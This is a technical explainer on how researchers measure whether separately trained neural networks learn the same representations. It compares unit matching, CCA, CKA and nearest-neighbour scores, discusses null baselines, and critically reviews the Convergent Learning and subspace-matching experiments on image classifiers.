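# What "the same representation" means: neurons, subspaces, features and geometry in claims that neural networks converge

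## What it can mean for two networks to represent the same thing

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It passes each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a stack of layers. Each layer turns what it receives into a list of numbers, which is the layer's representation of the input. Before training, the network's internal weights are random. A number called the seed determines them, and often the order of the training examples too. Training then adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Two runs with different seeds end with quite different weights, but researchers often report that the networks have learned the same representations.

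People who study the internals of neural networks usually examine one network at a time, and their findings are more useful if separately trained networks work alike. The evidence on whether they do is hard to interpret. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, observed that popular similarity measures often disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, put 24 measures through six tests and identified the underlying problem as the lack of a general ground truth for a measure to reflect. Some of the disagreement goes away once we specify what the two networks are supposed to share.

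### The activation matrix and the four grains

The responses of one network layer to *n* inputs can be written as a table, called the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. A unit is a single neuron or, in the convolutional layers common in image networks, one channel, which holds the responses of one small filter across the image. *X* is network A's activation matrix, and *Y* is network B's for the same inputs in the same order.

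The rows of the two tables then correspond, since row 12 is the same photograph in both, but the columns don't. The fifth unit of network A has no particular relation to the fifth unit of network B, and the two layers may not even have the same number of units. Methods for comparing networks differ mainly in how they handle this mismatch, and that choice determines what kind of thing the two networks are claimed to have in common.

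At the level of individual units, the claim is that networks A and B each have a unit that responds strongly to the same inputs and weakly to the same others. This claim is about single columns of the networks' activation matrices. Reports of "universal" neurons, which recur in language models trained from different seeds, are claims of this kind. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, call one-to-one matching of neurons the most stringent notion of similarity.

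At the level of subspaces, two networks represent the same thing when each has a group of units whose weighted sums produce the same set of response patterns. That set is the subspace. The individual units of the two networks need not resemble each other. Suppose network A has one unit that tracks an object's height and another that tracks its width, while network B has one unit for height plus width and another for height minus width. Adding B's units gives twice the height, and subtracting them gives twice the width, so the subspace is the same even though neither of B's units tracks height alone.

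The grain of features exists because single neurons make poor objects of study. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of what it responds to may not add up to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that researchers train on a layer's activations to get something cleaner. It rebuilds each activation vector *h*, that is, each row of the activation matrix, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

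$$h \;\approx\; b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j(h)\, d_j , \qquad a_j(h) \ge 0 \text{ and mostly } 0 .$$

Here *b* is a constant vector and *m*, the size of the dictionary, is usually much larger than the number of units. A feature is one entry *j* of the dictionary, with activations $a_j(h)$ and a decoder vector $d_j$, the direction the feature adds when active. Training pushes the sum towards *h* while keeping the number of active features small, in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing. The claim at the level of features is that networks A and B both have a feature that is active on the same particular set of inputs and inactive on the rest.

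Feature activations form a table with one column per feature, so a researcher can compare features with the same arithmetic used for units. A researcher cannot directly compare decoder vectors across two networks, because each vector belongs to the activation space of one particular layer and the networks share no axes. The features an SAE learns also depend on the SAE's own random seed, so a feature missing from the second network's dictionary may still be present in that network.

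Finally, networks A and B can share a geometry, meaning that both place one input close to a second and far from a third. This claim concerns only the rows (inputs), not the columns (neurons). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses this sense of sameness when it proposes that networks converge, as they grow, on one shared statistical model of reality. It characterises a representation by its kernel, the table of inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs. In the stronger version of a geometric claim, the distances themselves agree between the networks, while in the weaker version only the lists of which inputs are near each other agree.

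### Invariance

Every similarity score is unaffected by some differences between networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a score *s* as invariant to a set of changes if applying any of them to either representation leaves the score unchanged: $s(X, Y) = s(\varphi(X), \varphi'(Y))$ for all $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ in the set. The score therefore does not distinguish between two representations that differ only by such a change.

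Three sets of changes matter most, and each includes the one before it. A permutation reorders the units. A rotation here means any orthogonal change of axes, including reflections. It can mix the units but keeps all distances between inputs. A linear map multiplies the activations by any invertible matrix, so it can also stretch and shear them.

Nobody objects to ignoring permutations, since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, but researchers disagree about how much more to ignore. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 for ignoring all linear maps, because the next layer begins by multiplying the activations *X* by a weight matrix *W*. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *X* with *XA* and *W* with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the product unchanged, so everything the network does afterwards is also unchanged.

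In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) accept the algebra but argue that a similarity score should not ignore all linear maps, because some such maps affect training. In a linear model, gradient descent (the usual training procedure, which takes small steps that reduce the error) learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the activations changes what the next layer learns. They also found that the directions of greatest variation are similar in networks with different starting weights. A score that ignores all linear maps discards this information. They recommend ignoring only rotations and a single overall change of scale.

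The two sides are partly answering different questions. Raghu's argument concerns what a later layer *could* compute from the activations, and Kornblith's concerns what training tends to produce. Raghu's standard is the natural one for judging whether information is available, but a weak one for judging whether two networks are organised alike.

### Four formulas

Below, each column of *X* and *Y* is centered to have mean zero, $x_i$ is the *i*-th column of *X*, and $y_j$ is the *j*-th column of *Y*.

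Unit correlation compares columns one pair at a time. A matching then gives each unit *i* of network A a partner $m(i)$ in network B, either one-to-one or by taking the best partner for each unit even if several units choose the same one. The score is the average over the *p* units of network A:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top y_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_j\rVert}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} r_{i\,m(i)} .$$

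The formula divides by the length of each column, so multiplying any one unit by a positive number does not change the result. Reordering the units does not change it either, but mixing them together does.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works with weighted sums of units. It finds the weights *w* and *v* for which *Xw* and *Yv* correlate as strongly as possible, records that correlation as $\rho_1$, and repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found, until the smaller layer has no units left to use:

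$$\rho_i = \max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\, Yv), \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i ,$$

with *p* now the number of units in the smaller layer. The average $\bar\rho$ is unchanged by any linear map of either layer. Only the subspaces count.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, goes by way of the inputs. The matrix $XX^\top$ lists the inner product of every input with every other input, as network A represents them, and $YY^\top$ does the same for network B. CKA treats the two tables as two long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

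$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotations and overall scaling leave it unchanged. Stretching a single unit does not. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA resembles a CCA in which each direction counts in proportion to the variance it carries, and it follows that two layers can score high by agreeing on a few large directions while differing in all the small ones.

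Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) drops the distances and keeps only the lists. Let $N_k^X(i)$ be the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in network A, and $N_k^Y(i)$ the *k* nearest in network B. The score is the average share that the lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\right| .$$

A nearest-neighbour score ignores any change that leaves each input's list of nearest neighbours intact, including rotations, overall scaling and a good deal of uneven stretching. Huh and colleagues chose this type of score partly because they doubted that the exact similarity of unrelated things matters much. They scale every activation vector to length one before looking for neighbours, but the example below uses plain distance.

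### A worked example

Suppose network A has two units, and four inputs produce the activation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). These vectors are the corners of a square.

Suppose first that network B has the same square rotated by 45 degrees. Rotation doesn't change any distances, so CKA and mKNN are 1. CCA is also 1, because rotating the axes doesn't change which weighted sums are available. But each unit of B is an equal blend of both units of A, so no unit of either network correlates above 0.71 with any unit of the other.

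Multiplying the first unit of the unrotated square by 3 gives (3, 0), (0, 1), (−3, 0) and (0, −1). Matched units still correlate at 1, and CCA is still 1. For CKA, the diagonal entries of $Y^\top X$ are 6 and 2, and their squares sum to 40. The norms in the denominator are √8 and √328, so the score is 40 / 51.2, or 0.78. The stretch also changes which inputs are neighbours. In the square, the two nearest inputs to (0, 1) were the adjacent corners, but after the stretch the nearest is the opposite corner, (0, −1). With *k* = 2, two of the four inputs each lose half of their original neighbours, so mKNN is 0.75.

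In the last case, each network has a single unit. On four inputs, network A's unit takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 7, and network B's takes 0, 1, 10 and 1000. For every input, the order of the other three by distance is the same in both networks, so the nearest neighbour is too. CKA, which for one-unit layers is the squared correlation, is 0.84.

| Network B compared with network A | Unit correlation | CCA (average) | Linear CKA | mKNN (*k* = 2) |
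|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square turned by 45 degrees | 0.71 at best | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First unit multiplied by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| One unit: 0, 1, 3, 7 and 0, 1, 10, 1000 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1 |

Agreement at one grain sometimes implies agreement at another. If network B's units are exactly network A's in another order, then all distances between inputs are equal in the two networks, and if all distances are equal, so are all lists of neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. The turned square has equal distances without any matching of units, and the pair of single units has equal neighbours without equal distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves a finer version, in which the distances determine their own order from smallest to largest, that order determines how each input ranks the others, and the rankings determine the neighbour lists.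 The single-unit case is an instance of the paper's more general point that a nonlinear change of distances that keeps their order leaves every neighbour list unchanged but can still lower CKA.

So far this section has considered exact sameness, which real networks never reach. When the distances between inputs are only nearly equal in two networks, an input's nearest neighbours can still differ. Shi and colleagues show that an input keeps the same *k* nearest neighbours if the gap between its *k*-th and (*k*+1)-th smallest squared distances is more than twice the largest change in any of its squared distances from one network to the other. Adding inputs to the test set narrows that gap, so a small discrepancy that has no effect on the neighbours among a hundred inputs can change them among ten thousand.

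The scores can't be ranked from strict to lenient so that passing one means passing all the more lenient ones. Unit correlation is invariant to the scale of each unit but not to rotation, while CKA is invariant to rotation but not to the scale of each unit. The stretched square therefore gets a perfect score on unit correlation and 0.78 on CKA, while the turned square gets a perfect score only on CKA. No score can be invariant to just these two changes. Kornblith and colleagues point out that any linear map breaks down into a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis and another rotation. A score that is invariant to both rotation and the scale of each unit is therefore invariant to every linear map, which puts it at the grain of subspaces, along with CCA.

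With real networks, the choice of similarity score can reverse a result. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the layer of another network that scored as most similar, and counted how often it was in the same position. This happened 99.3% of the time with linear CKA and 1.4% with average CCA. On Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, all the scores they tried did reasonably well. The test assumes that layers in the same position are the most alike. That is plausible, but a defender of CCA could answer that layers in different positions may well span similar subspaces.

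### Null baselines

With only four inputs, the stretched square's CKA of 0.78 is no evidence that the two networks are related. Shuffling the four rows of *Y* pairs network B's response to one input with network A's response to another. Of the 24 possible orders, eight give 0.78 and the other sixteen give 0.39, so a third of all arrangements score as high as the true one. The turned square's perfect CKA also recurs in a third of its shuffles. The mKNN score of 0.75 compares with an average of 0.67 over all shuffles.

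A null baseline is the score a method gives when the sameness it tests for is absent. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that no similarity score can be interpreted without one. They shuffle the order of one network's inputs many times, compute the score for each shuffle, and count how often it is at least as high as the score for the true pairing. Shuffling preserves each network's own properties, such as its width and the spread of its activations, and removes only the pairing between the two networks' activations.

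The score expected by chance differs between methods and can be far from zero. For mKNN it is exactly *k* / (*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand inputs. For CKA it grows with the ratio of units to inputs. If two layers of *d* units each contain only independent random noise, their CKA is about *d* / (*n* + *d*), so two such layers with 4,096 units would score about 0.95 on 200 inputs. With so many units and so few inputs, the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another in both layers, so both tables of inner products have off-diagonal entries that are small compared with the diagonal, which makes the tables look alike.

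Real activations are less spread out than noise, which lowers the figure, but inflated scores are still a risk in practice. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on detecting whether one language model derives from another, confirms with random data that the CKA of unrelated representations can approach 1, and notes that an existing detection method uses 200 inputs. Debiased CKA, a corrected estimate, removes most of this effect but can't remove all of it, because no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, as *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves.

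CCA does worse when there are few inputs. After centring, responses to four inputs can vary in only three independent directions, so any two layers with three independent units each span the same subspace and get a CCA of 1, whatever the networks have learned. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any score unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same value for all layers with at least as many independent units as there are inputs. Williams and colleagues describe this problem as overfitting. The more freedom a method has to align two layers before comparing them, the more inputs it needs.

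Unit correlation also has a chance level. Correlations between unrelated units scatter around zero, but matching selects the highest of many, which will be well above zero. With 1,000 candidate partners and 1,000 inputs, the highest accidental correlation is typically about 0.10, and with 100 inputs it is about 0.3. The same problem arises when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Gröger and colleagues show that this inflates the results for deeper networks, which offer more pairs to choose from. They correct for this by applying the whole procedure, including selecting the maximum, to the shuffled data as well.

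Comparing against shuffled inputs tests only whether two networks are related at all. A claim about matching units needs a stricter baseline, the score that remains when the geometry is the same and the axes are random, because two layers that share only their geometry will still have units that correlate. If the square in the worked example is rotated by a random angle, each unit's best correlation, ignoring sign, averages 0.90. In a larger experiment, that score might look like strong evidence of matching neurons when compared with shuffled inputs, but here it is high only because each layer has just two units. A claim that *training* makes networks alike needs a comparison with untrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues made this comparison for classifiers trained on two different sets of images, and found that the early layers of the trained networks were far more similar to each other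 than to those of untrained networks.

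## Four image classifiers matched unit by unit

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues ran the first experiment to distinguish networks that share individual units from networks that share only groups of units spanning the same subspace. They compared networks trained from different random starting weights. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2016, and its networks are long out of date, but later researchers still use its methods and cite its conclusions.

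The four networks closely follow AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. Li and colleagues trained all four on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's designers had split some layers in two so that the network would fit on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed the split because they wanted any grouping among the units to come from training. Each trained network labelled between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly. Most of the comparisons are between two of the networks, Net1 and Net2.

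### Two ways to pair the units

Li and colleagues treated a convolutional unit's response at each position in each validation image as a separate measurement. For each layer, they correlated every unit of Net1 with every unit of Net2. Conv1 has 96 units, so its correlations form a 96 by 96 table, with Net1's units as rows and Net2's as columns.

They chose correlation because it ignores the scale of a unit's responses, which varied a lot in these networks. The conv2 unit of Net1 that responded most strongly to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 averaged about 27. But correlation misses nonlinear relationships, so they repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's response reduces uncertainty about another's, whether or not the relationship is linear. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed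 the same.

Many-to-one matching takes the highest correlation in each row of the table. One-to-one matching uses each row and column exactly once and maximizes the sum of the chosen correlations. Because of this extra constraint, its total can't exceed the many-to-one total.

The two methods picked the same partner for most units. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If Net1 uses six units for human faces and Net2 uses five, one-to-one matching pairs five of the six and leaves the last with an almost unrelated partner.

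A small example shows how the matching method affects the measured similarity. Suppose Net2 has five uncorrelated face units, $u_1$ to $u_5$, and a sixth unit $z$ that is unrelated to faces. Net1 has the same five face units and a sixth that blends two of them, $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The blend correlates at 0.71 with both $u_1$ and $u_2$. Many-to-one matching from Net1 to Net2 can pair the blend with either of them, even though both already have a match, and the average correlation is 0.95. One-to-one matching pairs the blend with $z$, at a correlation of zero, and the average drops to 0.83. Yet all six of Net1's units are exact linear combinations of Net2's units.

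The many-to-one score also depends on which network comes first. If we start from Net2, the five face units have perfect partners and $z$ has none, so the average is 0.83 instead of 0.95. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out this asymmetry and proposes a score that is the same in both directions. For layers of equal size, this score equals the average correlation under one-to-one matching. It still forces every unit to have a partner, so *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) allows some units to stay unmatched.

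### Units with no good partner

In conv1, the correlations under many-to-one matching ranged from nearly 1 for the best-matched unit to about 0.3 for the worst. Li and colleagues found that 17% of Net1's conv1 units had no match in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3, 92% in conv4 and 75% in conv5. They do not specify which of the two matchings they used for these figures, and one-to-one matching would give the higher ones.

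They call 0.5 a modest threshold, and it is. If we scale two units to have mean zero and variance one, and use the first unit's response as a guess at the second's, the mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-x)^2\big] = 2 - 2r .$$

Always guessing a unit's average activation gives an error of 1. Using its partner's activation as the guess gives the same error at a correlation of 0.5, so a partner below that threshold predicts the unit less accurately than a constant does. By that standard, more than nine in ten conv4 units in Net1 had no usable counterpart in Net2.

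Li and colleagues' counts only partly support their summary, which describes conv1 and conv5 as the layers with the highest matches and the layers between as worse. Conv4 does rank lowest, but conv5 falls well below conv2 and conv3.

Li and colleagues took the poorly matched units to be rare features that some networks learn and others don't. But a correlation can also be low because a unit mixes features that the other network represents separately. In the example above, the blended unit has no equivalent in Net2, although Net2 has both of the features it blends. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2026) develops a related hypothesis. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, each neuron must carry a mixture, and two networks can represent the same features in different mixtures. Unit matching would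 then underestimate their similarity. Correlations between single units can't distinguish between these explanations, and Li and colleagues went on to try predictions from several units at once.

### The sparse mapping layer

The new method predicts each unit of one network as a weighted sum of the other network's units at the same image position. With *X* and *Y* as the two activation matrices and *W* as the table of weights, Li and colleagues trained this mapping layer to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the weights:

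$$\min_W \;\lVert Y - XW\rVert_F^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,j} \lvert W_{ij}\rvert .$$

The penalty applies to every nonzero weight, so when $\lambda$ is large, each prediction uses only a few units. When $\lambda = 0$, the map can be dense, meaning that every unit may contribute to every prediction. One-to-one matching is the strictest case of this scheme, in which *W* must be a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.

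Li and colleagues connected the three kinds of map to an old debate about whether networks use local or distributed codes. In a local code, individual units matter and reappear when another network is trained, so one-to-one matching works across the layer. In a fully distributed code, the units are only a convenient set of axes for a large subspace, so predicting one network's units from another's takes a dense map. They also described an intermediate, "slightly distributed" code, in which a few units of one network are enough to predict a unit of the other.

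In the example with the face units, the blended unit is slightly distributed. A permutation fails to match it, but a sparse map with two weights of 0.71 predicts it perfectly, so a dense map could do no better. The sixth unit therefore counts as "absent from Net2" under the permutation and "fully present" under the sparse map, even though the data are the same.

In the real networks, the effect of relaxing the map varied by layer. The losses below are the mapping layer's prediction errors at four penalty strengths.

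| Layer | Units | No match above 0.5 | No penalty | Penalty $10^{-4}$ | Penalty $10^{-3}$ | Penalty $10^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

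In conv1 and conv2, a penalty of $10^{-3}$ set most of the weights to zero and hardly raised the error. Li and colleagues concluded that these two layers mix local and slightly distributed codes. With the somewhat stronger penalty they chose for conv1, $10^{-2.6}$, the map used an average of 4.7 units to predict each unit. For conv2, at $10^{-3}$, it used 2.5.

The two averages don't show that conv2 has the more local code, because the conv2 map also predicts less well, with a loss of 0.392 compared with 0.235 for the conv1 map. A map can use few units because few are needed, or because adding more would not improve prediction enough to offset the penalty. The penalty also raised the conv1 loss considerably, from 0.170 to 0.235.

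The baseline for these losses is the error of a map with all its weights at zero. Li and colleagues scaled the activations so that each image's representation had a length of about 1. They trained their networks with Caffe, a software package whose standard squared-error loss halves the total. If they also used that loss for the maps, the baseline would be about 0.5. The table fits this reading, because the strongest penalty brings the loss close to 0.5 in every layer.

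Measured against 0.5, the sparse map for conv1 accounts for about half of the variance in the units it predicts, and the one for conv2 for only about a fifth. Single partners could already predict much of that fifth. A unit with a correlation of *r* can predict a share $r^2$ of its partner's variance, and 63% of conv2 units had a partner with a correlation above 0.5, so single partners could predict at least about 16% of the variance on average across all conv2 units. Using a few units instead of one may therefore have gained rather little in conv2.

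In the later layers the mapping failed even without a penalty. Li and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why, and they leave open whether the representations really differ or the map was poorly trained. A training problem seems more likely, because in all five layers the loss was lower with a small penalty than with none. A fully trained map without a penalty cannot do worse on its training data than one with a penalty, because it could use the same weights. Either the training stopped too early (the losses are those after 4,500 steps) or the unpenalised maps had begun to fit chance patterns in the data.

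Conv5 is the clearest case. A quarter of its units had a partner with a correlation above 0.5, so choosing one partner per unit and weighting it correctly would account for at least 6% of the variance. A dense map can reproduce any such choice, yet this one accounted for only about 3%, if 0.5 is the right reference point. Its poor fit is therefore not evidence that Net1 and Net2 have different subspaces in conv5.

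### Testing the claim about subspaces

One of the paper's main conclusions is that units span low-dimensional subspaces that are common to several networks, while "the specific basis vectors learned are not." The basis vectors are the individual units, taken as axes of the subspace. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper about why networks trained on hard tasks come to align, repeats the claim as a finding of early work and does not limit it to particular layers.

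The evidence for the two halves of the conclusion comes from different layers. The evidence that networks have different basis vectors is strongest in conv4, where almost no unit had a good partner, but the mapping layer gives no usable information about subspaces there. The evidence for shared subspaces is strongest in conv1, where most of the basis vectors seem to be shared too, since 83% of the units had a partner above 0.5. Conv2 is the best candidate for a layer with shared subspaces but different basis vectors, but its sparse map left most of the variance unexplained.

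Li and colleagues also looked for the subspaces by grouping units from both networks into clusters. One method started from the conv1 mapping weights and repeatedly merged the two units, or groups of units, with the largest weights between them. Most of the first merges joined one unit of Net1 with one of Net2. Somewhat larger clusters contained several units from each network. Li and colleagues illustrate two with four units from each and describe them as four-dimensional subspaces. This is reasonable evidence for small shared groups in conv1, though the weights only predict one network's units from the other's, not the reverse. In the face example, Net2 can predict all of Net1's units, but Net1 can't predict $z$.

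The second method, in the paper's supplement, covers all five convolutional layers, so it could in principle provide what the mapping layer did not. It puts all the correlations between units, within and across the two networks, into one table, then groups the units into clusters whose members correlate strongly with each other and weakly with other units. In conv1, one cluster contained units from both networks that respond to edges at 135 degrees. In conv2, four units from Net1 and three from Net2 all responded to green objects, which fits the idea that networks can use different numbers of units for the same function.

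For conv3 to conv5, the supplement gives only the reordered correlation tables and curves of the average similarity within each cluster, with no examples of what the units respond to. The curves stop at 100 clusters, although the procedure produced 130, 155 and 131 in these three layers. Li and colleagues explain that they left out the tail, where clusters contain units from only one network and the similarity between networks is zero. The omitted tail is largest in conv4, which also had the most unmatched units.

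Even a complete plot would not show whether the networks share a subspace, because units can be correlated without spanning the same subspace. Suppose Net1 has the units $s+a_1$ and $s+a_2$, and Net2 has $s+b_1$ and $s+b_2$, where all five variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Any two of the four units correlate at 0.5, so a method based on correlations would group them together. CCA, which compares the subspaces, finds one pair of directions with a correlation of 0.67 and a second pair with a correlation of zero. The networks have only $s$ in common, imperfectly measured, and no weighted sum of Net1's units equals a weighted sum of Net2's unless all the weights are zero.

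The method can also miss shared subspaces. If Net1 has 25 uncorrelated units and Net2 has the same 25 after a random rotation, the subspace is identical, but the correlation between a unit in Net1 and a unit in Net2 is typically only about 0.2 in magnitude. Li and colleagues ignored correlations below that threshold when they clustered conv2. For conv3 to conv5, the clustering therefore shows that some groups of units are correlated across the two networks, but not whether the groups span the same subspace.

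The paper's history helps explain why its conclusion goes further than its evidence. The abstract of a preliminary workshop version of *Convergent Learning* already contains the claim about subspaces in almost the same words, and the only methods it lists are matching and clustering by correlation. The longer paper added the mapping layer, which strengthened the case in the first two layers, but kept the general wording. Other researchers later compared the subspaces directly.

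### Later retests

Other groups have since retested the results on newer networks, and some have rotated a layer to test whether the axes defined by its units matter. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared layers of ResNet and VGG image classifiers using a permutation, a rotation and an unrestricted linear map, and scored each on held-out images. The scores rose in that order, but the linear map scored only slightly higher than the rotation. Unlike the 2015 mapping layers, their linear maps also worked in the deeper layers, which makes it more likely that the earlier failure in conv3 to conv5 came from how the maps were fitted.

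These studies also tested untrained networks, which Li and colleagues had not done, and the results conflict. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, used a one-to-one matching score on small image classifiers of different widths. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones. Kapoor and colleagues found that scores on all three of their measures were higher after training, most clearly in the deeper layers. In early convolutional layers, however, similarity changed little during training and sometimes fell, which they attribute to such layers computing something close to a linear function of the image even before training. Some of the good matching in conv1 may therefore have existed before the four networks were trained.

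## Subspaces shared by two networks: an experiment and a theorem

Li and colleagues concluded in 2015 that separately trained classifiers share subspaces, although their methods could hardly test this beyond the first two layers. Wang, Hu and colleagues, including John Hopcroft from the 2015 group, compared subspaces directly in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) and found almost nothing in common in most layers. Researchers who used other similarity scores on similar networks found much more in common. A theorem also shows that if two networks give exactly the same outputs, and there are enough different outputs, the last layer before the output must span the same subspace in both.

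### Groups of units with the same span

Let *G* be a group of units in network A and *H* a group in network B. As before, $x_i$ and $y_j$ are columns of the two activation matrices, and the span of a group is the set of all weighted sums of its columns. Wang and colleagues call the pair (*G*, *H*) an approximate match, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(x_i,\, \mathrm{span}(H)\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert x_i\rVert \ \text{ for every } i \in G, \qquad \mathrm{dist}\big(y_j,\, \mathrm{span}(G)\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert y_j\rVert \ \text{ for every } j \in H .$$

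The distance is the length of what is left of a unit's column after subtracting its best linear prediction from the other group. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the two spans are equal. When $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the other group must account for at least 75% of the squared length of every unit's column. For units with mean zero, one partner can do this alone only if its correlation with the unit is at least 0.87, whereas Li and colleagues had counted a unit as matched at a correlation of 0.5.

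The union of two matches is also a match, because adding units to a group can only enlarge its span, and enlarging a span never increases the distance to it. The union of all matches is therefore a match too, called the maximum match. Wang and colleagues use the share of the two layers' units that belong to it as their similarity score.

They find the maximum match by pruning:

1. Start with all the units of both layers.
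2. Delete every unit of network A that the remaining units of network B cannot predict within the tolerance.
3. Delete every unit of network B that the remaining units of network A cannot predict within the tolerance.
4. Repeat until a full pass deletes nothing.

One deletion can lead to others, because it may shrink a span that units of the other network depend on. But the procedure never deletes a member of the maximum match, because the units that member depends on are always still there.

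In the earlier example with face units, Net2 has five face units and an unrelated unit *z*, while Net1 has the same five and a blend of two of them. With zero tolerance, all six of Net1's units lie in Net2's span, but *z* is outside Net1's span, so the first pass deletes it. The second pass deletes nothing. 11 of the 12 units remain, so the score is 0.92.

A high score doesn't show whether the networks agree unit by unit or only as whole layers, so Wang and colleagues also look for simple matches, which are not unions of smaller matches. Every match is a union of simple matches. In the face example, each of the five face units forms a simple match with its copy. The blend belongs to slightly larger ones, such as the match between the blend and $u_1$ in Net1 and $u_1$ and $u_2$ in Net2. To find a simple match containing a given unit, the algorithm starts with the maximum match. It tries leaving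 out each unit in turn, prunes again, and keeps the smaller result if it still contains the given unit.

With zero tolerance and linearly independent units, there is at most one simple match per unit. With a positive tolerance, the number of simple matches can grow exponentially with the size of the layer. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the sizes of simple matches from repeated randomised searches instead of listing every match.

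### Near-zero scores in VGG and ResNet

Wang and colleagues tested two families of image classifier, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. For each setting, they trained five networks from different starting weights and averaged the score over all pairs. The CIFAR-10 networks with reported accuracies classified between 91% and 95% of the validation images correctly, so poor training does not explain low scores there. The scores varied little from pair to pair.

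In most convolutional layers the maximum match was very small, and in deep networks it was almost empty. Scores were higher near the input. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of weights in each early filter, which limits how much the layers can differ when given the same pixels. Scores were often higher near the output too, where two accurate networks must produce nearly the same outputs. VGG16 on ImageNet had no such rise, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its relatively low accuracy.

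Small simple matches were rare in every layer, even layers near the input and output where the maximum match was large. Wang and colleagues conclude that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons learns a similar representation in two networks. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the first layer in the 2015 experiment, where 83% of the units had a partner with a correlation above 0.5.

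Part of the answer is the stricter threshold. Wang and colleagues' supplement includes a construction to prove that simple matches can be exponentially numerous, and it also shows how much the threshold can matter. Each network has *n* units at right angles to one another, and each unit has one obvious partner in the other network. For a large layer and a tolerance of 0.3, the cosine between the partners' columns is about 0.91, which is an excellent one-to-one match by most standards. But a partner alone leaves an error of about 0.42, which is over the tolerance, and the smallest matches contain half of each layer. Two networks can therefore lack small simple matches even when every unit has a close partner.

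The scores also need a baseline, because Wang and colleagues report some similarity even between two untrained networks. They attribute this to drawing all the starting weights from the same distribution. A trained and an untrained network differ much more. A modest positive score therefore doesn't prove that training made two networks alike. Brown and colleagues' later result with one-to-one matching supports the same caution.

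### What SVCCA and CKA found across seeds

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), published a year before Wang and colleagues' paper, introduced a two-step version of CCA. The first step replaces each layer's units with the directions in which its activations vary most, keeping enough to cover 99% of the variance. The second step applies CCA to these directions and averages the correlations. In the paper's example of why plain CCA isn't enough, a 50-dimensional layer gets the same CCA correlations with two 200-dimensional layers. Both contain the original 50 directions, but one adds 150 directions of noise and the other adds 150 useful directions. The first step is meant to separate the two cases by discarding directions with very little variance.

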